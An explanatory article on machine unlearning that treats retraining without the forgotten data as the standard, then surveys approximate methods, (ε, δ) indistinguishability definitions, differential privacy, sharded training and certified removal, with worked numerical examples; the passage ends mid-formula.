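# Exact retraining as the standard for machine unlearning, and whether approximations meet it

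## What is machine unlearning, and why is a retrained model its standard?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. By the usual standard, the altered model should resemble the one the developer would have got by leaving those data out from the start. The most direct way to get that model is to retrain without them, so a retrained model serves as the basis for comparison.

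People want data removed from models for different reasons. Some have withdrawn their consent. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, reproduce an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants. Researchers could no longer use the data of participants who had withdrawn, but they had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Privacy laws in Europe and California also give people a right to have personal data erased, though lawyers still dispute how far that right extends to trained models. Copyright owners, similarly, object to developers using their works without permission.

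Other requests come from the model's owner, because the data were bad. Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), describe a worm detector that stops producing useful signatures once an attacker slips fake network traffic into its training data. They also mention a colleague whose friend borrowed his laptop and searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The colleague's phone kept showing him news about the show even after he deleted the search record. Large language models raised a further worry about hazardous knowledge. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) lists dangerous capabilities, along with private data and toxic text, among the things developers now hope to erase.

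Deleting a document from disk does not change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output, and the trained model runs on those weights alone. What the model learned from the document can't be removed by erasing one particular weight, the way a database record can be removed by deleting its row. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes what a language model took from a text as "smeared across billions of weights".

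The training set, D, is divided into the forget set, F, which is the data whose effect is to be removed, and the retain set, which is the rest of D. The original model is trained on all of D. Applying an unlearning method to it produces an unlearned model, while running the original training procedure from scratch on the retain set produces a retrained model. Exact unlearning produces models with the same probability distribution as retraining does. Approximate unlearning is meant to come close to that distribution with less computation.

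### Where subtraction is enough

For some models, exact unlearning is easy. Suppose a model stores only the mean of its training data and the number of data points. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it stores a mean of 5 and a count of 3. If the owner of the 9 asks for it to be deleted, we can multiply the mean by the count to recover the total, 15, subtract 9 to get 6, and divide by the two remaining points. This gives 3, exactly the mean that training on 2 and 4 alone would have given, without using either data point again.

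Cao and Yang built their method on the observation that many older learning algorithms depend on the data only through a small number of sums. For example, a naive Bayes classifier estimates how often a feature appears in malicious programs by dividing one count by another. If 40 of 100 malicious samples have the feature, and the owner removes one of those 40, the new estimate is 39/99. An owner who stores the counts with the model can subtract the unwanted sample from them and get a result identical to retraining. On Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, Cao and Yang found that unlearning a sample took just under a second, while retraining took 26 hours.

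### Why a neural network resists it

A neural network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the current weights, so an example also influences the adjustments that come after it. Subtracting the adjustments made on that example therefore doesn't remove all of its influence.

A toy example shows why subtracting a data point's update may not remove its full effect on a model. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in the training data. If the numbers arrive in the order 2, 9, 4, the weight goes to 1, then 5, then 4.5. The 9 raised the weight by 4, and subtracting that 4 from the final weight gives 0.5. Retraining on only 2 and 4 gives 1 and then 2.5. The results differ because the 9 also changed the effect of the 4, which lowered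 the weight by 0.5 when the weight was at 5 but would have raised it by 1.5 from 1.

In this simple case, the 9's contribution is easy to remove. The final step halved it from 4 to 2, and subtracting 2 from 4.5 gives 2.5. In a deep network, each step depends on the weights through a long nonlinear computation, and there is no known efficient formula for tracing one example's contribution through all the later steps. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason the problem is hard. It adds that training is random. Training shuffles the data, and parallel hardware can change the order of operations. Order matters even in the toy example, where the sequence 2, 4, 9 ends at 5.75 instead of 4.5. Two models trained on the same data will therefore generally differ. This variation is called retraining noise, and because of it, a difference between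 two sets of weights does not by itself show that the training data differed.

Cao and Yang anticipated part of this problem. They warned that when an algorithm learns in rounds, removing one sample may change one round and therefore every later round. They proposed subtracting as much of the sample's contribution as possible, then resuming training from the old state, which should already be nearly right. This produces exactly the retrained model if training can reach only one final state, but training a deep network can reach many.

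### From a malware detector to deep learning

Cao and Yang introduced both the term "machine unlearning" and the retraining standard. They asked that unlearning be "complete", and measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. Three of their four test systems scored 100%, and the fourth, a spam filter for social networks, scored 99.4%. For randomized algorithms, they required only that the unlearned system match one of the possible retrained systems.

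Several groups extended the idea in 2019. Ginart and colleagues replaced the match between single models with a match between probability distributions, which is necessary when training is random. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, applied the idea to deep networks. They altered the weights of image classifiers and compared the results with "gold-standard" models that had never been trained on the forgotten data. Bourtoule and colleagues, also working with deep networks, required the two distributions to be identical. Current work still uses the standard set by *Machine Unlearning* and its successors, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes retraining on the retain set as "widely regarded as the *gold standard*".

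Nobody has to inspect a retrained model to know that it meets the standard. The forget set had no part in producing its weights, so nothing the model does is due to those data. Bourtoule and colleagues call this a certificate to the data's owner. The guarantee holds for any architecture, even if we don't know where a network stores what it has learned. This assumes that the account of the training run is honest and that the forget set contains everything at issue.

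Retraining is hard to use in practice because it takes so much computation and labour. Ginart and colleagues point out that retraining allows deletion with any learning algorithm, so they see the difficulty as entirely computational. Large models can take weeks or more to train, and deletion requests keep arriving. A developer could save up requests and retrain periodically, which Liu thinks is a practical way to honour withdrawals, but the data would stay in use until the next retraining. The developer must also find everything to leave out, and Liu's example is every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Research is affected too. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) uses retraining as the baseline for its image models but omits it for its language models because it would take too much computation.

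### The cheaper methods

Most approximate methods fine-tune the original model, which means they continue training it for a short while, usually on a small, specialised dataset. They differ in which data they use and in whether the training raises or lowers the model's error on that data.

Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its examples, whereas gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and Prenkaj and colleagues note that the weights can drift until the model no longer produces coherent text.

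*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name (NPO) to fix this. NPO adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by treating each forget example as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. Training pushes down the model's probability for each example, but less strongly as that probability falls relative to the original model's.

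In fine-tuning on the retain set, the developer trains the model a little longer on only the data it may keep, and hopes that the forget set's influence will fade. The slides *Machine Unlearning*, by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, describe a 2023 unlearning competition that used this method as its baseline. Developers also combine it with other methods to protect general performance. For example, one variant in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the NPO term a weight of 0.05 and ordinary training on the retain set a weight of 0.95.

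Task-vector subtraction fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, records how each weight changed, and then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) used it to reduce toxic output and to make models worse at a chosen task, such as reading text in images, with little effect on other tasks. This resembles the subtraction in the mean example, but the vector records the effect of training on the material again, which may differ from the effect the material had the first time.

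A last family of methods disrupts internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network as it processes an input. When the input concerns the unwanted subject, training scrambles these patterns or steers them towards those of a refusal, leaving the later layers little usable information. The training is also designed to keep the patterns the same for all other inputs.

One common way to check whether such a method has worked is membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they have trained on, so unusually high confidence is a clue. In one experiment in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), with a forget set of 1% of the training data, such a test scored about 60 on the original model and 50 on the retrained model. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing,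 and 100 is perfect.

In the same experiment, the retrained model still classified 94.2% of the forgotten images correctly, almost the same as its 94.3% on test images, because it had learned from other images what such things look like. An unlearned model that got every forgotten image wrong would therefore be a poor match for the retrained one, even though it might appear to have forgotten more thoroughly.

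### Two aims under one name

That result is fine if the aim was to remove the influence of particular data, but it is a problem if the aim was for the model to stop recognising what was in them. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that reads handwritten digits. Suppose the system is required to forget the digit 9, and the engineers delete "9" from the list of possible answers. The system will never output 9, but its weights may still hold everything it learned about the shape. This is suppression, in which the model stops producing something that someone could still recover from the weights.

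In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that research on generative models has conflated two aims, removal and suppression. Removal concerns identifiable items in the training set, while suppression concerns the model's outputs, often on a target like "Spiderman" or "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", for which no list of training examples exists. A patient leaving a medical study wants removal and may not care what the model can infer from other patients. A developer worried about weapons wants suppression, and would not be much reassured by a model that had never seen a certain paper on viruses but could work out its contents from textbooks. Retraining on the retain set satisfies the patient's request by construction, but whether it helps the developer depends on what else is in that set.

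## What does it mean to be indistinguishable from a retrained model?

Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues point out in their slides that, because of retraining noise, there is no single retrained model for an unlearned one to match. The standard therefore compares two distributions: how likely retraining is to produce each possible model, and how likely the unlearning method is to produce it.

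In the one-weight model from the previous section, the weight moves halfway towards each number in the data. Retraining on 2 and 4 in a random order gives 2.5 half the time and 2 the other half. An unlearning method that always returned 2.5 would always give a result that retraining could give, which is all that Cao and Yang required of randomized algorithms. But anyone who watched several runs could tell it from retraining, because 2 would never come up.

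Exact unlearning rules this out by requiring the two distributions to be equal. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in S] = Pr[retrained model is in S].

S can be any collection of models, such as all those that complete "Maria's phone number is" with the right digits. In the toy case, an exact method must return 2 and 2.5 equally often. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, credit this definition to Ginart and colleagues and restate it with the condition that the forget set be chosen independently of the trained model.

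### Allowing a small difference

Cheap methods rarely achieve equality, so most proofs settle for a bound on the difference. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gives the bound in its current form. An unlearning method and retraining are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S,

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

and the same holds with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped. Here e is the constant 2.718..., and ε (epsilon) is a number from zero upwards that limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare outcomes that break the ratio. When both are zero, the bound reduces to exact unlearning.

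The bound limits how well an auditor who is given one model can tell whether it was unlearned or retrained. Any test amounts to choosing a set S of models and flagging those in it as unlearned. If the test wrongly flags a retrained model with probability a, it correctly flags an unlearned one with probability at most e^ε·a + δ.

If a test has a false-alarm rate of 1% and δ is 0, it catches at most 2.7% of unlearned models when ε = 1. When ε = 0.1, it catches at most 1.1%, hardly better than flagging one model in a hundred at random. When ε = 5, the formula gives a limit of 148%, so the guarantee is compatible with a test that catches nearly every unlearned model. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, worry that companies will adopt large values and present the result to the public as a strong promise. They recommend that any public claim include the parameters.

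Gupta and colleagues use only the first inequality, following Ginart and colleagues. They reason that nobody should find strong evidence that the developer skipped retraining, but that strong evidence that the developer did retrain is harmless. This choice affects which methods qualify. The method that always returns 2.5 returns it twice as often as retraining does, so it passes the one-sided test with δ = 0 and ε = 0.69, since e^0.69 is about 2. It fails the two-sided test unless δ is at least 0.5, because retraining returns 2 half the time and the method never does.

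### Which retraining is the reference?

Guo and colleagues introduced a definition called certified removal in 2019. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) restates it as a two-sided (ε, δ) bound for the removal of one record. The reference is plain retraining, which runs the original training procedure on the data without that record. A developer who meets this definition with small ε and δ can tell the record's owner that the model is close to what ordinary training would have produced without that record.

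In 2021, Sekhari and colleagues used a different reference, a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same unlearning procedure with an empty deletion request. This suits methods that finish by adding random noise to the weights. Ordinary retraining adds no such noise, so an auditor could immediately tell a retrained model from an unlearned one. Running the procedure on both models makes the comparison fair because both receive the noise.

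However, the reference then does not have to resemble ordinary retraining. A procedure that always returns the same untrained network meets this definition, because it returns that network with or without a deletion request. Requiring the unlearned model to be accurate rules out this case but not subtler ones. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) constructs one for simple models whose training error has a single lowest point.

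When a deletion request arrives, the procedure usually returns weights close to those of the original model, which was trained on all the data. In the reference run, which uses the retain set and an empty deletion request, it usually returns weights close to the retrained solution. In both cases it occasionally samples weights from a wide region around the retrained solution, large enough to contain any original model that a permitted deletion could have started from. The reference run could therefore always produce a model near the original, though this is unlikely.

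For a model with one weight and ε = 6, their formulas imply that the procedure returns a weight near the original about 99% of the time after a deletion request. If the original and retrained solutions are far apart, the reference run returns a weight that close to the original only about once in 400 runs. The ratio of these probabilities is about 400, or e^6, so the procedure satisfies the definition. Plain retraining always gives the same weight here, so an auditor who used it as the reference could tell the procedure's output from the retrained model almost every time.

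The trick helps only when ε is large compared with the number of weights. For smaller ε, Regehr and colleagues prove that no method can be much more accurate than retraining. They also describe a second procedure that checks whether it is in a reference run and, if so, returns a noisier model. They consider this contrary to the spirit of unlearning and propose requiring the reference run to be accurate too.

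*Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) uses an even looser condition, requiring only that the unlearned model be close to the output of some retraining algorithm. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* uses a "suitable" retraining procedure as the target. Such definitions are useful for proving theorems, but two certificates with the same ε can guarantee quite different things if their reference procedures differ. If the developer would never have used the reference procedure to train a model for release, closeness to its output is weak evidence that the unlearned model resembles the one people would otherwise have got.

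### The link to differential privacy

The (ε, δ) bound comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that a computation's output depends very little on any one person's record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its output distributions on any two datasets that differ in one record are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and by adding noise during training.

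A developer who trained with differential privacy can therefore honour a deletion request without changing the model. The datasets with and without the record differ only in that record, so the original model's distribution is already within the bound of the retrained model's. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records deleted. Regehr and colleagues note that ε-unlearning for up to m records requires training that is (ε/m)-private for each one. For 100 deletions at ε = 1, training must achieve ε = 0.01 per record.

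Exact unlearning does not imply differential privacy, because a retrained model may have memorised every record in the retain set. Differential privacy has to hide every record in advance, since the developer doesn't know which ones will be deleted, and this reduces accuracy. In the setting studied by Regehr and colleagues, retraining after deleting m of n records adds an error of order (m/n)². Differential privacy adds roughly (d/ε)² times as much, where d is the number of weights, ignoring constants and logarithms.

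Unlearning methods can do better than differential privacy because they take the records to remove as input. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a main result from Sekhari and colleagues showing that methods storing extra information about the training set can handle strictly more deletions than methods that rely on differential privacy alone. However, storing this information creates a risk that it will leak.

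### Weights, outputs and test scores

So far S has been a set of models, and the auditor can inspect all of their weights. A bound over models covers everything that can be computed from the weights, including every prediction a model would make. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues define their guarantee over models, even though their users see only predictions.

Matching outputs on all possible inputs is a weaker condition. Suppose a developer retrains a network without the forgotten record, then hides a copy of the record in weights that never affect the outputs. No query would reveal the record, but anyone who opened the weights file could read it. This risk may be acceptable for a service that keeps its weights secret, but it is serious for a model that anyone can download.

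Most experiments measure a still weaker standard, whether the models' outputs match on a test set. Two models can agree on 10,000 test questions and differ on the next one, perhaps a paraphrase that would bring out the forgotten text. Cao and Yang's completeness score, for example, is the share of test inputs on which the two models make the same prediction. The 2023 unlearning competition also used outputs, because its organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, couldn't estimate distributions over millions of weights. They instead compared the distributions of a single output number for each forget example, running many attacks on each example and keeping the worst result.

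Such estimates can show that a method fails, because one successful test breaks the bound, but not that it succeeds, since somebody may later find a better test. Brimhall and colleagues complain that researchers who prove certified removal for a model's weights then usually evaluate it using only membership inference on the model's outputs.

### Counting only feasible tests

The (ε, δ) bound covers every possible test, including tests that no computer could finish. Cryptographers usually require only that no feasible computation can break a cipher, and Brimhall and colleagues apply this standard to unlearning. They define "computational unlearning" as a game between an adversary and a challenger.

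The adversary chooses a training set. The challenger trains the original model on it and gives the adversary that model and the code for training and unlearning. The adversary then chooses a forget set. The challenger makes one unlearned model and one retrained model, shuffles them, and asks the adversary which is which. In the white-box version the adversary sees both sets of weights, and in the black-box version it can only send inputs to the models. An unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary (one whose running time grows at most polynomially) can win more than half the time by more than a negligible margin. A negligible margin shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as a chosen security parameter grows.

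This definition is looser than the (ε, δ) bound because it ignores tests that are infeasible to run, but it is much stricter in other respects. The adversary has the original model, and an unlearning method that only meets a fixed tolerance, such as ε = 0.1, fails.

One simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, does pass. It stores its training examples and labels a new input by looking up the most similar ones. Deleting an example from the store gives exactly the model that retraining without it would give, so the adversary can only guess.

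Brimhall and colleagues prove that when training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can pass the test. The adversary runs the unlearning code on the original model and checks which of the two candidates is identical to the result. This fails only if the retrained model happens to be identical too. The theorem rules out several published methods, including certified removal methods whose only randomness is in the original training. When training is deterministic, the adversary can rerun it instead, so the unlearning method has to reproduce the retrained model exactly.

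A developer can lose this game even if the model has kept nothing from the forget set. Suppose the developer unlearns by retraining from scratch with a fixed, published random seed. The resulting model does not depend on the forget set, but the adversary can repeat the run and recognise the model every time. The theorem therefore shows that the definition requires fresh randomness, which is separate from whether forgotten data can be recovered.

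Their other main theorem concerns differential privacy. Suppose a developer adds differentially private noise to a model's answers and handles deletion by returning the original model with fresh noise. This method passes the black-box game only if the privacy parameters ε and δ are both negligible. But the adversary can request deletion of the whole training set, so the original model would have to be indistinguishable from one that had learned nothing, which makes it useless. Brimhall and colleagues limit this result to noise added to the answers, so it does not cover noise added during training.

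They also played the game with real models. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and tested four unlearning methods:

- *Bad teacher* trains the model to respond to forget examples as a randomly initialised network would.
- *Amnesiac unlearning* keeps track of the training batches that contained forget examples and tries to reverse their updates.
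- *Selective synaptic dampening* shrinks the weights that carry the most information about the forget set.
- *Certified deep unlearning* comes with an (ε, δ) proof and adjusts the weights using an estimate of the effect of removing the data.

The adversary used two simple scores. One was a membership inference score on the forget set, and the other measured how far a candidate model's predictions on slightly noisy copies of the forget images had moved from the original model's. With randomly chosen forget sets and 128 trials for each method and size, the adversary identified the unlearned model more than 60% of the time at every size, and did better as the forget set grew. When the forget set was an entire class of 5,000 images, the adversary identified the unlearned model every time.

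The membership scores distinguished unlearned models from retrained ones because most unlearning methods had pushed the scores below a retrained model's. Their designers had treated a low score as success, but a retrained model has an ordinary score. The unlearned models could also be identified because they usually stayed closer to the original model than retrained models did.

Certified deep unlearning did badly despite its proof. When it had to forget 1,000 random images, the adversary was right every time at all five noise levels tested. More noise moved the unlearned model further from the original, and at some level between two of those tested, it would have moved about as far as a retrained model does. This score should stop working at that level, though other scores might still work.

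Brimhall and colleagues explain that an unlearned model can stay within a bounded distance of retraining and still be consistently on the side nearest the original model. An adversary who has the original can look for this. The experiment shows that the certificate gives much less protection against someone who kept the original, which could be anybody if the model was downloadable. It doesn't refute the certificate, because the (ε, δ) definitions limit what an auditor can learn from the unlearned model alone. Brimhall and colleagues accept that certified removal with a tight enough bound may be a viable alternative when the original stays secret.

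### Choosing what to delete after seeing the model

The adversary in that game picks the forget set after seeing the original model, and real deletion requests may also depend on the model. Someone may ask for deletion because of what the model has revealed about them, or many members of a group may ask at once after researchers publish an attack that exposes them. Gupta and colleagues call such requests adaptive, and they violate the independence condition in Ginart and colleagues' definition.

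They show the damage with a method from Bourtoule and colleagues that splits the training data at random into parts and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on every prediction, and deleting a record requires retraining only the models trained on it. The method achieves exact unlearning if people choose their deletion requests in advance.

Now suppose that the dataset contains two copies of every example, that there are three parts, and that each model is a lookup table containing only the examples in its own part. The vote is correct when an example's two copies fall into different parts, since two of the three tables then contain it. This is true of about two thirds of the examples, and an adversary deletes exactly those. Every remaining example has both copies in one part, so the vote gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would split the data again and get about two thirds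 right. The unlearned ensemble therefore differs so much from a retrained one that no finite ε bounds the difference without a large δ.

Gupta and colleagues tried a similar attack on real networks, using ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, whose models they could inspect. They guessed which part of the training data each image was in by finding the model most confident about it, then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the parts. If the ensembles had been retrained from scratch, the models for those parts would be less accurate than the rest in half of all runs. The actual frequency was far enough from half to reject the claim of exact unlearning.

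Gupta and colleagues fix this by hiding the random split. They make the published predictions differentially private with respect to the random choices made in training, rather than the training data as is usual. Requests based on those predictions can then depend only slightly on the split, and the older proofs nearly apply. Each prediction uses up some of the privacy allowance, and when it runs out the developer has to retrain in full. Gupta and colleagues say the constants in their theorem are too poor to be useful in most realistic settings, but in their experiments modest noise in training was enough to defeat the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. Methods that are deterministic, or that draw all their randomness after the request arrives, don't have this problem.

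Chourasia and Shah argue that adaptive requests can expose a deleted record even after perfect retraining. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a dataset, which is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. People follow a known rule: they ask to delete all the negative numbers if the published sum is negative, and all the positive ones otherwise. This leaves only 2 in the first dataset and only −2 in the second, so somebody who knows the rule and sees only the new sum can work out whether the deleted record was −1 or 1.

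The retraining in this example was done correctly, but the information survived in the retain set because the deleted record had influenced who else left. How much this matters in practice depends on how predictable people's reactions are, and the example assumes they are perfectly predictable. It is still a counterexample to the idea that matching a retrained model always protects the person who asked to be deleted.

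Chourasia and Shah find another gap in definitions that consider one release at a time. A developer may store partial computations to speed up later deletions, and these can retain traces of deleted records. Each new model could then leak a little information about a deleted record while staying within the (ε, δ) bound, and someone who collected enough releases could reconstruct the record.

One proposal is to drop retraining as the reference. Instead, the unlearned model must be close to the output of some process that never received the deleted record or any request that the record influenced. The developer also may not carry hidden data-dependent state from one release to the next. An untrained network that ignores all data would satisfy this definition but fail a comparison with retraining, so the proposal requires accuracy separately.

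They also prove that protection against adaptive requests requires some privacy for the people whose data remains. They provide it by making training differentially private for the remaining records, but the guarantee weakens with every published model that requesters can consult before choosing what to delete.

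## When can a match with retraining be proved?

A developer who retrains from scratch needs no further proof, so one approach is to organise the original training to limit the compute needed for retraining. The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), from Bourtoule and colleagues. It is the voting ensemble that Gupta and colleagues attacked with adaptive requests.

### Splitting the data before training

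The developer randomly divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange weights or gradients, so a record can influence only the model for its own shard. Combining the models' predictions by vote uses no training data, whereas a component trained to weight those predictions might need retraining after a deletion.

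With 20 equal shards, a single deletion means retraining on a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks when the developer handles many requests together. If 20 requests fall on shards at random, a given shard receives none of them with probability (19/20)^20, or about 36%, so about 13 shards need retraining. Sixty requests would affect about 19 of the 20. This fits the experiments of Bourtoule and colleagues, in which sharding lost its advantage over full retraining once there were more than three times as many requests as shards.

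Slicing further reduces the amount of retraining. The developer divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training data one at a time, saving the weights before each addition. The model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on. If a deleted record was in slice 3, retraining can start from the weights saved just before slice 3 was added.

Suppose there are four slices and each stage makes the same number of passes over its data. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, or 10 in total. Deleting a record from slice 4 means repeating only the last stage, which takes 4 units. Deletions from slices 3, 2 and 1 take 7, 9 and 10 units. The average is 7.5, a quarter less than repeating every stage. With more slices, the average falls towards two thirds of the total, so slicing never makes deletion more than 1.5 times as fast on average. The developer must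 also store all the saved weights, which for 20 shards of 50 slices means 1,000 copies of the model.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested that arrangement on three datasets. Removing 8 records from 250,000 shopping histories was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and removing 18 images from about 600,000 pictures of house numbers was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes, removing 39 photos was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19 points.

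Accuracy drops on ImageNet because each of the 20 shards contains only about 64 photos per class. Each model therefore learns its classes poorly, and voting doesn't make up the difference. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points. Starting every model from a network already trained on public images helped more. With this pretraining and ten shards, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes, fell by about 4 points for the model's first guess and under 1 point for its best five.

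If the developer can predict who will ask for deletion, putting those people's records together in small shards further reduces the computation needed for retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to ask for deletion, and that grouping their records could worsen its predictions about them.

SISA is exact only relative to its own training procedure. After a deletion, the ensemble has the same distribution as an ensemble trained in shards on the retain set. It may differ greatly from a single model trained on the whole retain set, and on ImageNet it is much less accurate. A developer who would have released a single model therefore has to switch to an ensemble before training starts to make the proof possible.

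The match with retraining is exact if the developer assigns each record to a shard independently of the others. If the developer instead divides the data into equal shards, two deletions from the same shard leave it two records smaller than the rest, and a fresh equal split would never produce shards that uneven.

### Calculating the retrained answer

For some simple models, the developer can calculate what retraining would have produced. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) do this in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* with one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve.

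Training such a model means finding the weights w* where the total loss is lowest. The gradient of the total loss, its slope with respect to the weights, is zero there. Once we drop the forget set from the total, the remaining gradient g at w* is usually no longer zero, because the forgotten examples had been balancing the others. Newton's method also measures the curvature H, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. If the gradient changed at that rate all the way, it would reach zero at

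w = w* − H⁻¹g.

H is the Hessian, which for a model with d weights is a d-by-d table of numbers. If the model has one weight, H⁻¹g is g divided by H.

Fitting the line y = wx to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (1,4) by least squares gives a slope equal to the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 9/6 = 1.5. If the third point is to be forgotten, half the squared error on the other two is ½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 2)², and its gradient is 5w − 5. At w = 1.5 the gradient is 2.5 and the curvature is 5. A Newton step subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature, giving 1.5 − 2.5/5 = 1. Retraining on (1,1) and (2,2) gives the same line, y = x.

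One step is enough here because the loss is quadratic. Its gradient is linear, so the curvature measured at 1.5 is the same everywhere. Guo and colleagues note that the method therefore achieves ε = 0 for least squares without added noise.

For other losses, the curvature changes between the starting point and the minimum, so a single Newton step misses the minimum. Suppose the retained loss had the gradient e^w − e, which is also zero at w = 1. From 1.5, one Newton step reaches 1.107 and a second reaches 1.005. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) measures this error for logistic regression, a classifier with a non-quadratic loss, in models with as many weights as training examples. If the model and dataset both become four times larger, the error after one step halves, while the error after two steps falls to an eighth.

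An unlearned model can be very close to the retrained one and still reveal that the deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model with a feature that occurs only in that record. If training penalises large weights, as it commonly does, the feature's weight is exactly zero in a model retrained without the record. If the weight is 0.0001 in the unlearned model, anyone who sees it knows the record was used.

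To solve this, the developer draws a random vector b during the original training and adds the term b·w to the loss, which tilts it slightly in a random direction. After a deletion, the Newton step leaves a small gradient u where retraining would leave zero. But the gradient at these weights would be exactly zero if the random draw had been b − u instead of b, so retraining could have produced the unlearned model with a slightly different draw. If b is spread widely enough, the two draws are almost equally likely, and the ratio of their probabilities gives ε.

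This reduces accuracy. In the exponential example, one step leaves a gradient of about 0.31. If that were the largest possible leftover gradient, the theorem would require b to have a standard deviation of about 1.3 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. A value of b that size moves the retrained answer itself from 1 to about 0.32 or 1.40, depending on its sign.

The leftover is much smaller in a large dataset. Guo and colleagues bound its size by

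4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of examples, C is the largest gradient one example can have, γ limits how fast the curvature can change, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each further deletion adds its own leftover. The developer keeps a running total and retrains from scratch when it exceeds what b can hide. Deleting m records in one step is faster than deleting them one by one, but the bound then grows with m² instead of m, because the developer measures the curvature only once.

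On a scene-recognition task with a million images, a classifier that allowed for more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. A deletion took half a second, while retraining took two minutes. However, the classifier was only a final linear layer applied to features from a large network trained on a billion Instagram images, and the guarantee assumes that nobody will ask to delete any of those.

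When the earlier layers of the network also learn from private data, Guo and colleagues train them with differential privacy and apply the Newton step only to the final layer. At an ε of about 0.1, this gave 71.2% accuracy on images of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

The proof needs a convex loss, which has no separate valleys. The penalty on large weights gives the loss a single lowest point, and the proof also needs training to reach that point. Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't support the non-convex losses of deep networks.

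### What deletion costs in accuracy

Instead of taking a Newton step, a developer can continue ordinary training on the retain set, which takes less computation, and then add noise to hide the remaining difference from the retrained model. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi called this descent-to-delete. In the line-fitting example, each step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 halves the distance to the retrained answer, so the slope goes from 1.5 to 1.25, then 1.125. A strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) guarantees that the distance shrinks steadily in this way, so the developer can calculate in advance how many steps to take and how much noise to add.

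The saving over retraining can be small. Getting within 0.001 of the answer takes nine steps from the original model at 1.5 and ten when retraining from 0. In a large dataset, a single deletion moves the answer very little, so the original model starts much closer and saves more steps. But the saving grows only with the logarithm of how much closer it starts, which Regehr and colleagues call a logarithmic speed-up.

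Sekhari and colleagues defined a method's deletion capacity as the number of records it can delete before the model becomes too inaccurate. Regehr and colleagues give error rates that we can use to compare methods. With a million records, 10,000 weights, ε = 1 and a limit of 0.01 on the added error, differential privacy alone can handle about 10 deletions. Sekhari and colleagues' method, which adds noise after a Newton step, can handle about 3,200, and full retraining about 100,000. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

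Retraining can make a model less accurate if the people who leave differ from those who stay. If everyone over 60 leaves a medical study, a model retrained on the rest will be less accurate for the original population, however carefully the developer trains it.

Regehr and colleagues use this effect to find the best accuracy that any unlearning method can guarantee for smooth, strongly convex losses. ("Smooth" means that the gradient can't change too abruptly.) When people may delete up to m of n records from a model with d weights, the smallest possible error is roughly

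1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

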